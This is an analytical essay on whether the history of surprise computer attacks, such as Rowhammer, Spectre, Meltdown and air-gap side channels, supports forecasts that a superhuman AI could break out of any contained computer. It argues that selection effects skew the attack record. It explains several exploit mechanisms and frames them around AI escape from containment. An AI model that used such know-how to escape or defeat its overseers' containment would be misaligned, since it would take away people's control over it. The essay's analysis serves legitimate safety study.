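# Selection effects in arguing from the history of computer attacks to superhuman hackers

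## What is the argument from past surprise attacks to superhuman hackers?

Many attacks in the history of computer security surprised the people who designed the systems. Researchers have corrupted data in memory chips by reading them too often, worked out protected data from the time a processor takes to fetch it, and extracted secrets from machines that had no network connection. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) predict from this history that, since people found these attacks, an AI system much better than people at the same work would find more and could break into almost anything.

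The forecast matters in practice because several plans for handling a very capable AI rely on computers that it cannot break out of. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about such plans, titled the sixth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* list among the chapter's topics how an AI stuck inside a computer can threaten people, and call trying to counter or contain a superintelligent AI "a dicey affair".

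In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have repeatedly discovered attack classes that the designers of the affected systems had not imagined. (An attack class is a family of attacks that share one underlying mechanism.)
2. Many of those systems were in wide use for years, and capable engineers worked on them daily, before anyone noticed. The lack of a known attack on a system is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.
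3. Finding an attack is a search, and a more capable searcher finds more. A superhuman attacker, meaning an AI system better at finding and using flaws than any human team, would find attacks that people have missed.
4. A complex system has so many parts, and so many ways for the parts to affect one another, that its builders cannot check them all.
5. Therefore no complex system that people build is safe from a superhuman attacker.

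The argument's boldest defenders add that it is close to impossible for anything short of a superintelligence to build a system of any real complexity that could withstand an attack by one.

### Three surprises

Rowhammer is the favourite example because it looks so much like magic. A computer's main memory holds each bit, a one or a zero, as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip rewrites every cell at short intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and to read one cell the chip must switch on its whole row. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, showed that switching a row on and off many thousands of times between two rewrites disturbs the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. They tested 129 memory modules and produced errors in 110. A program could therefore change memory it had no permission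 to touch by reading its own memory very fast. The next year Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, at Google, used this to take over a machine. Their program filled the memory with page tables, the lists in which an operating system records what memory each program may use. It then switched rows on and off until a flipped bit made an entry in one page table point to another of the program's own page tables. The program could then edit its own permissions and reach all of the machine's memory.

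A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, an essay on what a superintelligence would mean for computer security, defines it as a mismatch between intended and actual behaviour. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. In this case, Seaborn and Dullien's program is an exploit, and the vulnerability it uses is the electrical disturbance between rows. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and many vulnerabilities never get one.

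Spectre and Meltdown, which several research groups disclosed together in January 2018, exploit a technique that makes processors fast. A processor can work much faster than main memory can deliver data, so instead of waiting, it carries out instructions before it has established that they should run. If they should not have run, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stay in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Any program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own reads, because cached items arrive sooner. In a Meltdown attack, a program requests one byte of the operating system's protected memory. The processor will block the request, but affected chips work ahead with the byte before the block takes effect. The attacker's next instruction uses the byte's value, a number from 0 to 255, to pick one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and read it. The block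 then cancels everything except the cached copy of that place. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte. In a Spectre attack, the attacker sends another program harmless requests until the processor predicts that one of the program's safety checks will pass, then sends a request that should fail. The processor runs ahead past the check, and the victim program's own instructions leave the trace in the cache.

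In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that he wasn't surprised chip designers had been building insecure hardware for twenty years, but was surprised it took so long to discover. He thought the people skilled enough to find these flaws had been busy with ordinary software bugs. Once researchers knew where to look, they found more flaws, and by November 2018 a single team had demonstrated seven further attacks on the same internal chip mechanisms.

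Spectre and Meltdown were surprise breaks in the sense the argument needs, which is successful attacks by a route that the system's designers had not considered. But the ideas behind them had been in print for over two decades. One reader of Schneier's post pointed to a 1995 conference paper, written under a programme of the US National Security Agency, that warned of timing leaks through the cache of Intel's processors. Another, who described years of work on hardware, recalled that engineers knew of such problems and assumed that software people did too. The episode is therefore poor evidence that finding such attacks takes genius, and better evidence that it takes somebody with the time to look. That may be the more worrying reading, since AI systems can supply attention in bulk.

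The remaining example is attacks on air-gapped computers, which their owners keep off every network. Such an attack usually needs a malicious program already on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby. The program turns an ordinary component into a transmitter. In PIXHELL, which Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University published in 2024, the program draws patterns on the screen that make the display's electronics whine at chosen frequencies, and a microphone about two metres away picks up the data. In earlier work, Guri and colleagues sent data through the noise of a hard disk and through radio waves from the wiring between processor and memory. All of these methods extract data slowly, and only from a machine the attacker has already compromised.

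Some leaks need no malicious program on the target. In 2023 Ben Nassi and colleagues recovered a 378-bit secret key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with it. While the phone computed, its power draw varied slightly with the key, and the light's brightness varied with the power draw. A camera that takes 60 frames a second can catch these changes because its sensor scans each frame line by line, so a close-up of the light gives tens of thousands of brightness readings every second. Engineers call a leak through a physical by-product of computation a side channel. Defenders of the argument like to present such cases as a quiz. They ask whether a superintelligence could read a secret key off the power light of a nearby device, and when the listener says that it obviously could not, they explain that people have already done it.

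### Why the examples persuade

Besides a list of clever tricks, the argument needs an explanation of why such tricks should exist in nearly every system. The best-known explanation is in Gwern Branwen's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*. Programmers work with abstractions such as "file", "password" and "permission", which are simplified descriptions of a machine that contains only bits, which are themselves only charge and heat. On this account, a hacker learns to disregard the descriptions and work directly with the parts. The essay describes the same habit in burglars who cut through a hotel's plasterboard wall when the door is too well guarded, and in the physicist Richard Feynman, who got at classified papers at Los Alamos by reaching into locked drawers from underneath.

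Gwern's central claim is that "permission" must stop existing at some lower level of a machine, because nothing in an electric charge corresponds to it. Unplanned routes therefore "must exist unless carefully engineered away". Rowhammer fits this claim well, because the page tables record who may access which memory but the memory cells do not. Meltdown also fits well, because the processor did check permission, but slightly too late.

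For the same reason, defenders of the argument are unmoved by mathematical proofs that a program is correct. A proof covers only what its description of the program includes. Suppose an engineer proves that a login program answers every guess with only yes or no. If the program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, "no" takes slightly longer to arrive when the opening characters are right. An attacker who can time the replies precisely can find the password character by character, even though the proof is still true. Gwern recounts how the cryptographer Matt Blaze attacked mechanical locks in much the same way. If a lock opens to both an ordinary key and a master key, someone with the ordinary key can work out the master key one cut at a time.

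How far the explanation reaches depends on how many systems fall under the exception "unless carefully engineered away". If careful engineering can close the routes in a system of useful size, the explanation predicts many broken systems and some sound ones. The argument depends on the stronger claim that people cannot do such engineering for anything complex. Gwern does not try to establish that claim in the essay, and the examples do not establish it either, since nobody designed commodity memory chips or fast processors with these attacks in mind.

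Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a draft entry from a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment, extends the argument beyond computers. A player who wants to win a game of chess can make better moves, but can also bribe the referee, drug the opponent, or swap the pieces while nobody is looking. A machine player might even make badly designed circuits act as a radio and so reach a nearby wireless network. The entry concludes that people should seriously consider that they may be unable to list in advance what a superintelligence might do, unless its options are extraordinarily narrow. It also points out that although a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, an AI could presumably not isolate any effect of that pull and control it. Similarly, every part of a machine slightly affects every other part, but an attacker needs the few effects it can control.

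Another version of the argument appeals to the gap in intelligence. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes an exchange between sober thinkers, who say that crossing an air gap may be physically impossible for anyone, however clever, and speculators, who respond with the example of a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and feels safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers that they are safe because they can't think of an attack. It doesn't help estimate how often an unforeseen route exists, because the storyteller chose a hiding place that humans are known to be able to reach.

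### Three conclusions that travel together

People who accept the argument, and people who reject it, often move between three claims as if they were one:

- Undiscovered attack classes exist.
- A superhuman attacker would find some of them.
- A superhuman attacker would succeed against a given target.

Each needs more support than the one before it, and the examples do not support them equally.

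The easiest claim to accept is that undiscovered classes of attack exist. Before 2014 there was at least one that almost nobody suspected, and before 2018 there was another. It would be odd if none were left. This claim follows from a few cases, however they were chosen, because showing that something exists takes only examples.

*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that few serious flaws remain within reach, even for a superhuman attacker. According to the post, a large share of the world's human and computing effort already goes into finding bugs in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and in common processor designs, so purpose-built teams and models would already have found any serious flaws at the edge of what can be found. It considers new discoveries such as Spectre very minor. The post also accuses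 the opposing side of imagining that one AI searches for flaws while nobody else makes progress.

The point about competition is a good one, since defenders can run the same searches and fix what they find. The claim that existing effort has used up the findable flaws is harder to reconcile with the history. Thousands of experts studied processors during the twenty years in which Schneier says the flaw went unnoticed, but they were looking elsewhere, so even a large total effort can leave whole areas unsearched. On the other hand, discovery sometimes requires experiments as well as thought. Kim's group learned how memory chips fail by testing real modules from several manufacturers. An attacker without such hardware would have to rely on theory and published results, and intelligence may only partly substitute for measurement.

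Whether an attack succeeds against a given target is a separate question, because it depends on that machine's hardware, software and defenses. Knowing a new class of attack does not give an attacker the conditions needed to use it. A Rowhammer attacker must run code on the target or induce it to make the right memory accesses, and the target's memory must be of a susceptible kind. PIXHELL requires a malicious program on the isolated computer and a microphone in the room.

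Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that an attack needs five things to go right, and that each has an even chance. The attack then works with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A sceptic may stop there. But a superhuman attacker might know fifty such routes, and if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80.

Now suppose all fifty routes share one step, such as getting any program onto the machine in the first place, and that step still has a 50 per cent chance of success. The overall chance of success drops to about 48 per cent, and adding more routes that need the same step can't raise it above 50. Confident sceptics tend to think about how many steps each route takes, while confident believers tend to think about how many routes there are. The chance for a real target depends on both, and on how many of the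 routes share the same few steps. We can't get any of these quantities from Rowhammer, Spectre or the air-gap leaks.

The conclusion of the numbered argument is even stronger because it covers every complex system. To reach it from the examples, one has to treat them as a guide to how systems in general fare under attack.

### The objection

One objection to that step is that the examples are a selected sample. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded. Rowhammer is in the record because it worked. If Kim's group had hammered their 129 modules and found no errors, few people outside the laboratory would have heard of it, and nobody would now cite the result as evidence that memory chips are sturdy. Researchers, journalists and conference organisers all have reasons to prefer a successful attack to a failed one.

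A common form of the problem is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. An investor who studies only the funds still trading will overestimate fund managers, because the worst funds have closed. Similarly, the history of computer attacks leaves out the attack ideas that failed, and a reader who sees only the successful ones will overestimate attackers.

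The objection applies not only to the three examples but also to the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which someone estimates the probability of a new case. The argument's reference class is famous surprise attacks that succeeded, so the attacker's success rate is 100 per cent because failures are excluded. The rate would be different for all attempts on all systems, and different again for only those attempts made on isolated, well-guarded machines.

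Researchers do occasionally publish failed attempts. Schneier's post reports that the team that demonstrated the seven new processor attacks in 2018 also tried six other variants of Meltdown without success. The post's title refers to the attacks that worked.

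## Why are successful attacks remembered and failed ones forgotten?

The six failed variants of Meltdown are on record because the team that tried them also had seven successes to announce. Most failed attacks have no accompanying successes. An attempt becomes widely known only if a researcher chooses the target, a conference accepts the paper, a journalist writes about it, and readers repeat the story. Successful attacks are more likely to get through each of these stages.

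### What researchers attack and publish

Researchers choose targets partly by how valuable a result would be. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), note that a demonstration of insecurity is more interesting if people believed the system was secure than if they already thought it was weak. A failed attack is less interesting if people trusted the system, because it confirms what they already believed, so it is hardly worth writing up. The argument about superhuman attackers relies on breaks of trusted systems, where successes and failures differ most in how interesting they are to report.

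Security researchers also seem to prefer attacking to defending. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited in 16 survey papers on the security of AI systems. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 644 to 518, or 1.24 to 1. The imbalance was larger in security conferences and journals, at 189 to 90, while AI conferences and journals were close to balanced. These figures depend on the choice of surveys, since the most lopsided one (34 attack papers for every defence paper) covers a single type of attack. They also don't show how many attacks failed or whether researchers reported the failures, since a field could publish mostly attack papers and still report every failure.

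Zhang says that attack and defence papers face different standards of proof. An attack paper needs one success, perhaps against one version of one model under friendly conditions. A defence paper has to show that the defence protects against many attacks, including ones that adapt to it, without making the system slow or useless. Zhang's example is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that a participant sends while several parties train a model together. The attack often works best when each update comes from a single training example, which is convenient for the attacker. Readers may remember that the attack works but forget this condition.

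Companies publish little about their own defences. Zhang cites a survey that reports no known industry defences against several forms of model extraction, the copying of a model by querying it. Such defences may still exist, so an attack with no published defence may fail against a real product.

Some people in computer security think the field overvalues attack papers. Herley and van Oorschot quote the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who accepts that somebody must uncover vulnerabilities but doesn't want to call the activity research. They also give the best argument for attack papers, which is that a few overturn a belief everybody relied on. Engineers used to assume that an attacker who could not insert code into a program could not make it do anything malicious. Return-oriented programming refuted this by stringing together fragments of the program's own legitimate code. Defenders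 needed to know that, and journals were right to print it. But when editors select papers for what defenders can learn from them, the published papers are not a sample anyone can use to estimate how often attacks work.

Measuring the publication filter would require comparing the attacks researchers published with all the attacks they tried, and no study appears to have done this. The closest is Groß's *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), which covers experiments on how people behave, for instance with passwords. Groß started from 146 studies published between 2006 and 2016 and collected 431 statistical results. The test for bias plots the size of each reported effect against its margin of error. Results from small studies vary widely, but they would scatter evenly around the true effect if researchers published everything. If disappointing results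 go unpublished, one side of the plot is thin. Groß found such an asymmetry, along with inflated effects in the weaker studies, though mixing very different kinds of effect can also distort the plot.

*Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) concludes that most results in the same kind of research are false, but it relies on assumptions about bias and prior probability that are hard to check. For technical work there are only warnings. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of automated methods for finding flaws, cautions that systems that improve detection are more likely to be published than systems that do not, but it does not measure the size of the effect.

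Groß's method would be hard to apply to attacks. A user study can come out positive by luck, but an exploit that reads another program's memory has usually done what its author says. Nearly all published attacks may therefore be genuine even if nearly all failures go unpublished, and no plot of the published results would show that the failures were missing. To record the failures, researchers would have to register their attempts before they knew the outcome, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

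### What the press reports and people retell

Journalists can write a story about a frightening number, but not about a company that hackers failed to enter. In an interview, IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley recalls a survey that put the cost of identity theft in 2004 at about $47 billion. He and his colleague Dinei Florêncio examined its method and concluded that nobody could trust the figure to within a factor of 100. The head of the US National Security Agency had called cyber-espionage the greatest transfer of wealth in history, relying on other people's numbers, one of which came from a survey with the same faults. Herley complains that people who should know better repeated the figures without asking where they came from. He does not think cybercrime is trivial, though. He cites one or two good studies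 that put spammers' earnings below $100 million worldwide, and thinks spam does far more damage than that by cluttering inboxes.

The same thing happens with stories about attacks. In January 2024 the Swiss newspaper *Aargauer Zeitung* reported that criminals had infected about three million internet-connected toothbrushes and used them to flood a Swiss company's website with traffic. News sites in several countries repeated the story within days. Fortinet, the security company that was the newspaper's source, then said that the toothbrushes were a hypothetical example from an interview and that its research contained no such attack. The newspaper's publisher replied that Fortinet had presented the case as real and had seen the text before publication. Nobody has identified the company whose website supposedly went down.

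A more serious case is still unresolved. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards, and that the boards had reached almost thirty companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied this in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another long article in 2021. Nobody has shown one of the chips in public. Such an implant is physically possible, so the story may be true in some form, but anyone compiling a careful list of attacks would have to mark it as uncorroborated.

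The older a story is, the more time there has been for its sources to be lost. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, pointed readers to an essay by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who argued that the world was doing well and had suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes that people kept warning about. One reader offered a counterexample, the 1982 explosion of a Soviet gas pipeline, supposedly caused by American sabotage. Another asked whether the story had any source besides Thomas Reed's book *At the Abyss*, having found only that and some explicit denials. A third cited a different book and said that people in the US government had taken credit. A fourth thought that the security industry was too ready to believe a fantastic claim "because it sounds clever".

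Blog comments cannot settle what happened in 1982, but it was right to ask about sources, because twenty retellings of one memoir are only one piece of evidence. Stories like these do little to weaken the argument's original examples, because Rowhammer, Spectre and the air-gap leaks all have working demonstrations that other people can examine. The stories do more to undermine people's general impression, formed from everything they have heard, that hackers have already done every strange thing imaginable.

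### The credit for warnings

Experts pass on warnings as well as reports, and a warning can spread without any attack. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), by the LessWrong user lc, describes how this happens. A POC, or proof of concept, is a demonstration that an attack works, usually under conditions the researcher chose. "GTFO" rudely tells people without one to leave. "Wordcelism" is internet slang for relying on clever verbal argument, and lc wanted AI alignment researchers to do less of it.

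Suppose one expert warns that a route of attack is important and another says it isn't. If nothing happens, the second expert was right but gets no credit, because the opinion seems obvious in hindsight, and within three years people have forgotten the first expert's mistake. If an attack does happen, the first expert seems prescient. According to lc, it therefore makes sense for experts to advance their careers by listing everything that could go wrong and taking credit when half of it does. Nobody credits the experts who correctly dismiss a threat, even when people see the evidence every day. For example, people call security standards horrific even though online banking works almost all the time.

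lc adds that alarm pays. Predictions of disaster raise the salaries that security researchers can expect, and a finding that some attack is useless in practice gives nobody a budget or a headline. The field also attracts people who already believe that computer security is a large problem and that they can help with it, so they are inclined to believe bad news about it. None of this requires anyone to lie.

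The last problem, which lc considers the worst, is that unskilled attackers are bad at imagining defenders. They can easily write an attack that an ordinary, security-aware programmer will find plausible, and are then shocked at how often their attacks "almost" work. lc attributes these near misses to engineers who anticipated the attempt and chose small technical details to defeat it, rather than to bad luck, and counts Rowhammer itself among the attacks that fail this way. Chess players call the corresponding error "seeing ghosts", where a player who cannot analyse a complicated position imagines threats that aren't there and loses by defending against them.

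lc gives no count of forgotten warnings, and the forgetting would make one hard to compile. The account is an insider's description of incentives, plausible in each part and unmeasured. It also concerns what people predict more than what they have demonstrated, so it weakens the reputation of pessimistic experts more than it weakens any published exploit.

lc thinks the security community found a remedy in the proof-of-concept norm. However well someone argues that a flaw exists, the community gives credit only after a demonstration, ideally on a product in use or at least on a toy program. lc admits that this sounds like a rule invented by an executive who wants to save money, and defends it with an imaginary conversation from the 1980s. A party guest worries that programs written in C can overwrite their own memory, and tells the developer of fingerd, a network service that the Morris worm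 actually exploited in 1988. Without a demonstration, they wrongly guess that an attacker would overwrite the program's instructions, so they make the instructions read-only, which is useless as a defence.

In the second version, the developer demands a proof of concept, and the guest spends eight weeks building one. The guest discovers that the dangerous target is a saved address that tells the program where to resume after a subtask. An overlong message can replace this address and send the program to instructions hidden in the message itself. They can now defend against this by forbidding the program from running anything stored in that part of memory, but lc concedes that an attacker would eventually get around the defence with return-oriented programming, which reuses the program's own code. The developer therefore learned from the demonstration to discard an imaginary attack and guard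 against a real one, but did not learn about return-oriented programming.

Readers raised this weakness. One asked how the norm fits the behaviour of cryptographers, who held a conference in 2006 on protecting data from quantum computers. Much of the world's encryption is safe only if nobody can factor very large numbers, and the best demonstration of a quantum threat at the time was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. Later demonstrations have not impressed sceptics. *Has quantum cryptanalysis actually achieved anything?* (efc, 2025) quotes the security researcher Peter Gutmann, who counts only the factorisations of 15 and 21 as possibly genuine and repeats the objection that even these used a form of the method that requires knowing the answer in advance.

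In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. This gave cryptographers a better reason to act than the demonstration they should have waited for under the norm, because the only remaining doubt was whether engineers could build the machine. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing, reports that the error rate of a quantum computer's basic operations has fallen from around 10 per cent in 1996 to around 0.1 per cent. In 2026 Gidney considered it a legitimate concern that quantum computers could threaten real cryptography before 2030, and noted that Google and Cloudflare were speeding up their move to new methods. Gidney expects sceptics to keep asking to be told when somebody has factored 21, but thinks this is the wrong measure of progress.

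The cryptographers of 2006 were right to start work on replacements, because the work takes many years and they knew exactly what would break and why. A sound theory of an attack, like a proof of concept, is a good reason to believe the attack would work. No theorem like Shor's supports the forecast that a superhuman attacker could break into almost anything. Gwern's account of abstractions explains why unplanned routes into systems should be common, but it doesn't identify which systems contain a usable one.

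Another reply came up in the comments on *why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, a LessWrong post whose readers argued over lc's norm. One of them quoted a notice from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Its developers had fixed crashes that showed signs of corrupted memory, and presumed that with enough effort somebody could have exploited at least some of them. They treated the crashes as security flaws even though they had no exploit. lc answered that they could do so because very similar flaws had already led to tens of thousands of serious exploits. This answer concedes that a long record of one kind of flaw justifies a presumption about the next flaw of that kind, without a fresh demonstration. Such a record justifies much less about kinds of flaw that nobody has seen.

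The commenter who did most to clarify the dispute pointed out in the same thread that people were confusing two conversations. In one, a critic asserts that a program contains a particular flaw, and the developer can fairly ask to see it. In the other, a developer claims to be 99.99999 per cent certain that the program has no critical flaw, and the critic can reject that confidence without naming one. By the same reasoning, someone who says that a superhuman AI will certainly escape from a given machine needs to explain how, and someone who says that it certainly won't needs to justify that certainty.

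### Why nobody can observe security

In lc's account, people forget the warnings that turned out wrong. Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) explains why many warnings can never be proven wrong. A claim that something bad will happen, with no date attached, could still come true tomorrow, no matter how long it has gone unfulfilled.

Herley considers the set Y of passwords that will protect an account from guessing, now and in the future. If an attacker guesses a password, we learn that it is not in Y. If nobody guesses it for ten years, we still don't know that it is in Y, because someone may guess it in the eleventh. The same is true however long we wait, so observation can never show that a password is in Y.

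Now take a claim that some precaution is necessary, such as "a secure password must have at least eight characters". Let X be the set of passwords that comply. The claim is that everything in Y is also in X:

Y ⊆ X.

To refute the claim that short passwords are insecure, someone would have to produce a short password that will never fail. Nobody can, since no observation can show that a password will never fail. Herley mentions that he used six lowercase letters as his password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own reasoning this doesn't refute the claim.

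A claim that the precaution is sufficient reverses the two sets:

X ⊆ Y.

One guessed eight-character password refutes the claim that eight characters are enough. Evidence can show that people need more protection than they thought, but never that they need less. As Herley says, the list of precautions can only grow.

In 1978 two researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, to stop users from choosing English words. This became a standard, but Herley and van Oorschot report that for three decades hardly anyone checked whether it worked. When researchers did, they found that it had not had the predicted effect. Another rule tells users to have a different password for every account. Herley cites a calculation for someone with 100 accounts and random passwords of 40 bits each. The passwords come to 4,000 bits, and remembering which belongs to which account adds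 about 525, so the total is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. Each password is sufficient to protect its own account, but advisers treated this sufficient measure as necessary and so required something users could not do.

Even the claim that a precaution improves security, rather than guarantees it, is often untestable. Herley observes that if people with the precaution fare no better than people without it, its proponents can still say that it is a second line of protection. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Proponents can also say that attackers have an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference, and then checking whether it does. He adds that an untested precaution may still be a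 good one.

This argument holds whether one attempt in two succeeds or one in a billion, so it doesn't prove that attackers always win in the end, as people sometimes think. Although nobody can observe that a system will stay secure forever, anyone with access can observe whether a given attempt worked by a set date. If testers attack a hundred systems for a month each and get into twelve, the success rate is 12 per cent, and they need not decide whether the other 88 are secure. The asymmetry therefore doesn't prevent testers from keeping a record of failed attempts as well as successes.

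In a history that lists only successful attacks, an old break stays on the list even after engineers have repaired the flaw. The list therefore gets longer every year, even in years when attackers are doing worse. Someone who judges by its length will think that attackers are steadily gaining.

The asymmetry also applies to the conclusion that no complex system is safe from a superhuman attacker. Herley remarks that a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is so loose that nobody can ever show it has been met. "Sufficiently intelligent" is just as loose. If a system withstands one AI, a believer can always say that a better one would have got in, so the system's survival can't count against the claim. A single break, however, refutes the claim that a particular system will hold. To make the first claim equally testable, a believer would have to name the AI, the target,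 the AI's starting access and a deadline.

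## How far can a selected record mislead?

Nobody has measured how strongly the record of computer attacks favours the successful ones, but arithmetic can show how much a given preference would distort it. Let p be the share of all systems that attackers have broken. Let b be the probability that the public hears of a break, and s the probability that it hears of a system that attackers tried and failed to break. Among the systems the public hears about, the broken share is

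pb / (pb + (1 − p)s).

The numerator counts the broken systems that the public hears about, and the denominator adds the survivors that it hears about.

Suppose attackers have tried to break 1,000 systems and succeeded with 100, so p = 0.1. The public hears about 90 per cent of the breaks (b = 0.9) and 1 per cent of the survivals (s = 0.01), so it knows of 90 broken systems and 9 survivors. Even if every report is true, about 91 per cent of the systems the public knows about are broken, although attackers broke only 10 per cent of the total.

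The odds that a known system was broken are the odds for all systems multiplied by b/s. In the example, the odds for all systems are 1 to 9 and b/s is 90, so the odds for known systems are 10 to 1. Because only the ratio of b to s matters, 91 per cent of known cases would still be breaks if the public heard about a tenth as many breaks and a tenth as many survivals. For the same reason, collecting ten times as many cases through the same channels doesn't correct the bias.

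Working out the true share of broken systems from the known share requires the ratio. The invented figures below all start from a record in which 91 per cent of known systems are broken.

| How many times likelier the public is to hear of a break than of a survival (b/s) | True share of systems broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

Zhang's comparison of attack and defence papers can't fill this gap, because a defence paper is not a report of a failed attack. Attackers keep many successes secret, so the ratio could even be below 1 for some kinds of target, and the record would then make attackers look weaker than they are. A list of famous breaks is the opposite extreme, with s equal to zero.

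### Why a long list of breaks settles little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result from another direction. Compare two hypotheses. On the first, attackers usually win, and have broken half of all systems. On the second, they rarely win, and have broken one in a hundred. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | usually) / P(evidence | rarely),

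where the odds are those of "usually" against "rarely", and P(evidence | usually) is the probability of seeing the evidence if attackers usually win. Evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose there are a million systems, of which 500,000 have been broken if attackers usually win and 10,000 if they rarely win. If one break in a hundred is strange enough to become famous, there are about 5,000 famous breaks in the first case and about 100 in the second. Somebody who believes that attackers usually win produces a list of fifty. There would almost certainly be at least fifty famous breaks in either case, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1 and the list hardly changes the odds.

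Even if the full list of famous breaks is much longer than fifty, as the believer may reply, we can't use its length as evidence without knowing what fraction of breaks become famous. Suppose there are 500,000 breaks in a world where attackers usually win, and 10,000 in a world where they rarely do. If one break in 10,000 becomes famous in the first world and one in 200 in the second, both have exactly fifty famous breaks. It is plausible that a smaller fraction would become famous where breaks are common. Conferences have a limited number of slots and readers remember a limited number of stories, so a break would have to be stranger to get noticed.

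The number of systems matters too. With only 100 systems, the second hypothesis predicts about one break, so a list of fifty would all but refute it. Lists are therefore more informative when they cover a small group completely. The software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme (2024) mentions in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that Manfred Paul alone demonstrated working exploits for Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest. There are few major browsers, so these four could not have been picked from thousands that withstood attack. Some selection remains, however, because the attacker was hardly chosen at random.

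One system drawn at random from the million would be better evidence than the list. If attackers have broken it, the odds shift towards "usually" by a factor of 0.5/0.01 = 50. If attackers have broken none of ten randomly drawn systems, the odds shift towards "rarely" by a factor of (0.99/0.5)¹⁰, or about 926. A counted record, which lists failed attempts as well as successes, is much closer to a random draw than a list of famous cases is, though it isn't quite one.

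### What selection leaves standing

One confirmed break proves that a design people thought safe was not, however many failed attempts went unreported. Böhme gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers had proved would keep one program's data from another. The proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, but it did not cover what an attacker could learn from timing, and the Spectre attack later violated the guarantee. Even though this case is hand-picked, it is enough to refute the claim that a proof of this kind rules out every leak.

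For the same reason, selection doesn't weaken the claim that undiscovered attack classes exist. It also doesn't affect what we can learn from a demonstration about how an attack works. The number of confirmed breaks is still a minimum for the total.

None of this shows how often attackers succeed. Herley points out that "insecure" can mean either that a bad outcome can happen or that it will. He quotes a textbook that conflates the two by telling defenders that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification for moving from "can" to "will" is that many computer attacks cost almost nothing to try. A confirmed break shows that the outcome can happen, but to conclude that it will, we need success rates and costs, and a selected record is a poor source for both.

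Böhme argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws, which is a stronger claim than that some systems have them. He compares security tools to fishing nets, and thinks every net lets some fish through. He describes nine difficulties, such as hidden assumptions and trust in other people's software, and gives examples of attackers exploiting them. The examples show that the difficulties are real, but they can't show that every large system has an exploitable flaw, though a defender would be wise to assume so.

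Selection distorts other figures besides success rates. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, the oldest of them 27. This proves that a flaw can go unnoticed for 27 years, but not that flaws typically last for decades, because a search in 2026 can find only flaws that nobody had fixed by then. It would miss a flaw introduced in 1999 and repaired in 2000. Selection can also distort comparisons between kinds of system. If researchers are keener to publish breaks of phones than of lifts, phones will look less secure even if they are not.

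### What a run of failures shows

Suppose now that somebody has kept count, and that attackers have made n serious attempts on a system without success. Let q be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and assume that it is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. The probability that all n fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of q that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the solution of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

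q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 20 independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of success is about 14 per cent. For a larger number of failures, n, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut that medical researchers call the rule of three. A hundred failures lower the limit to about 3 per cent, but lowering it to one in a million takes about three million failures.

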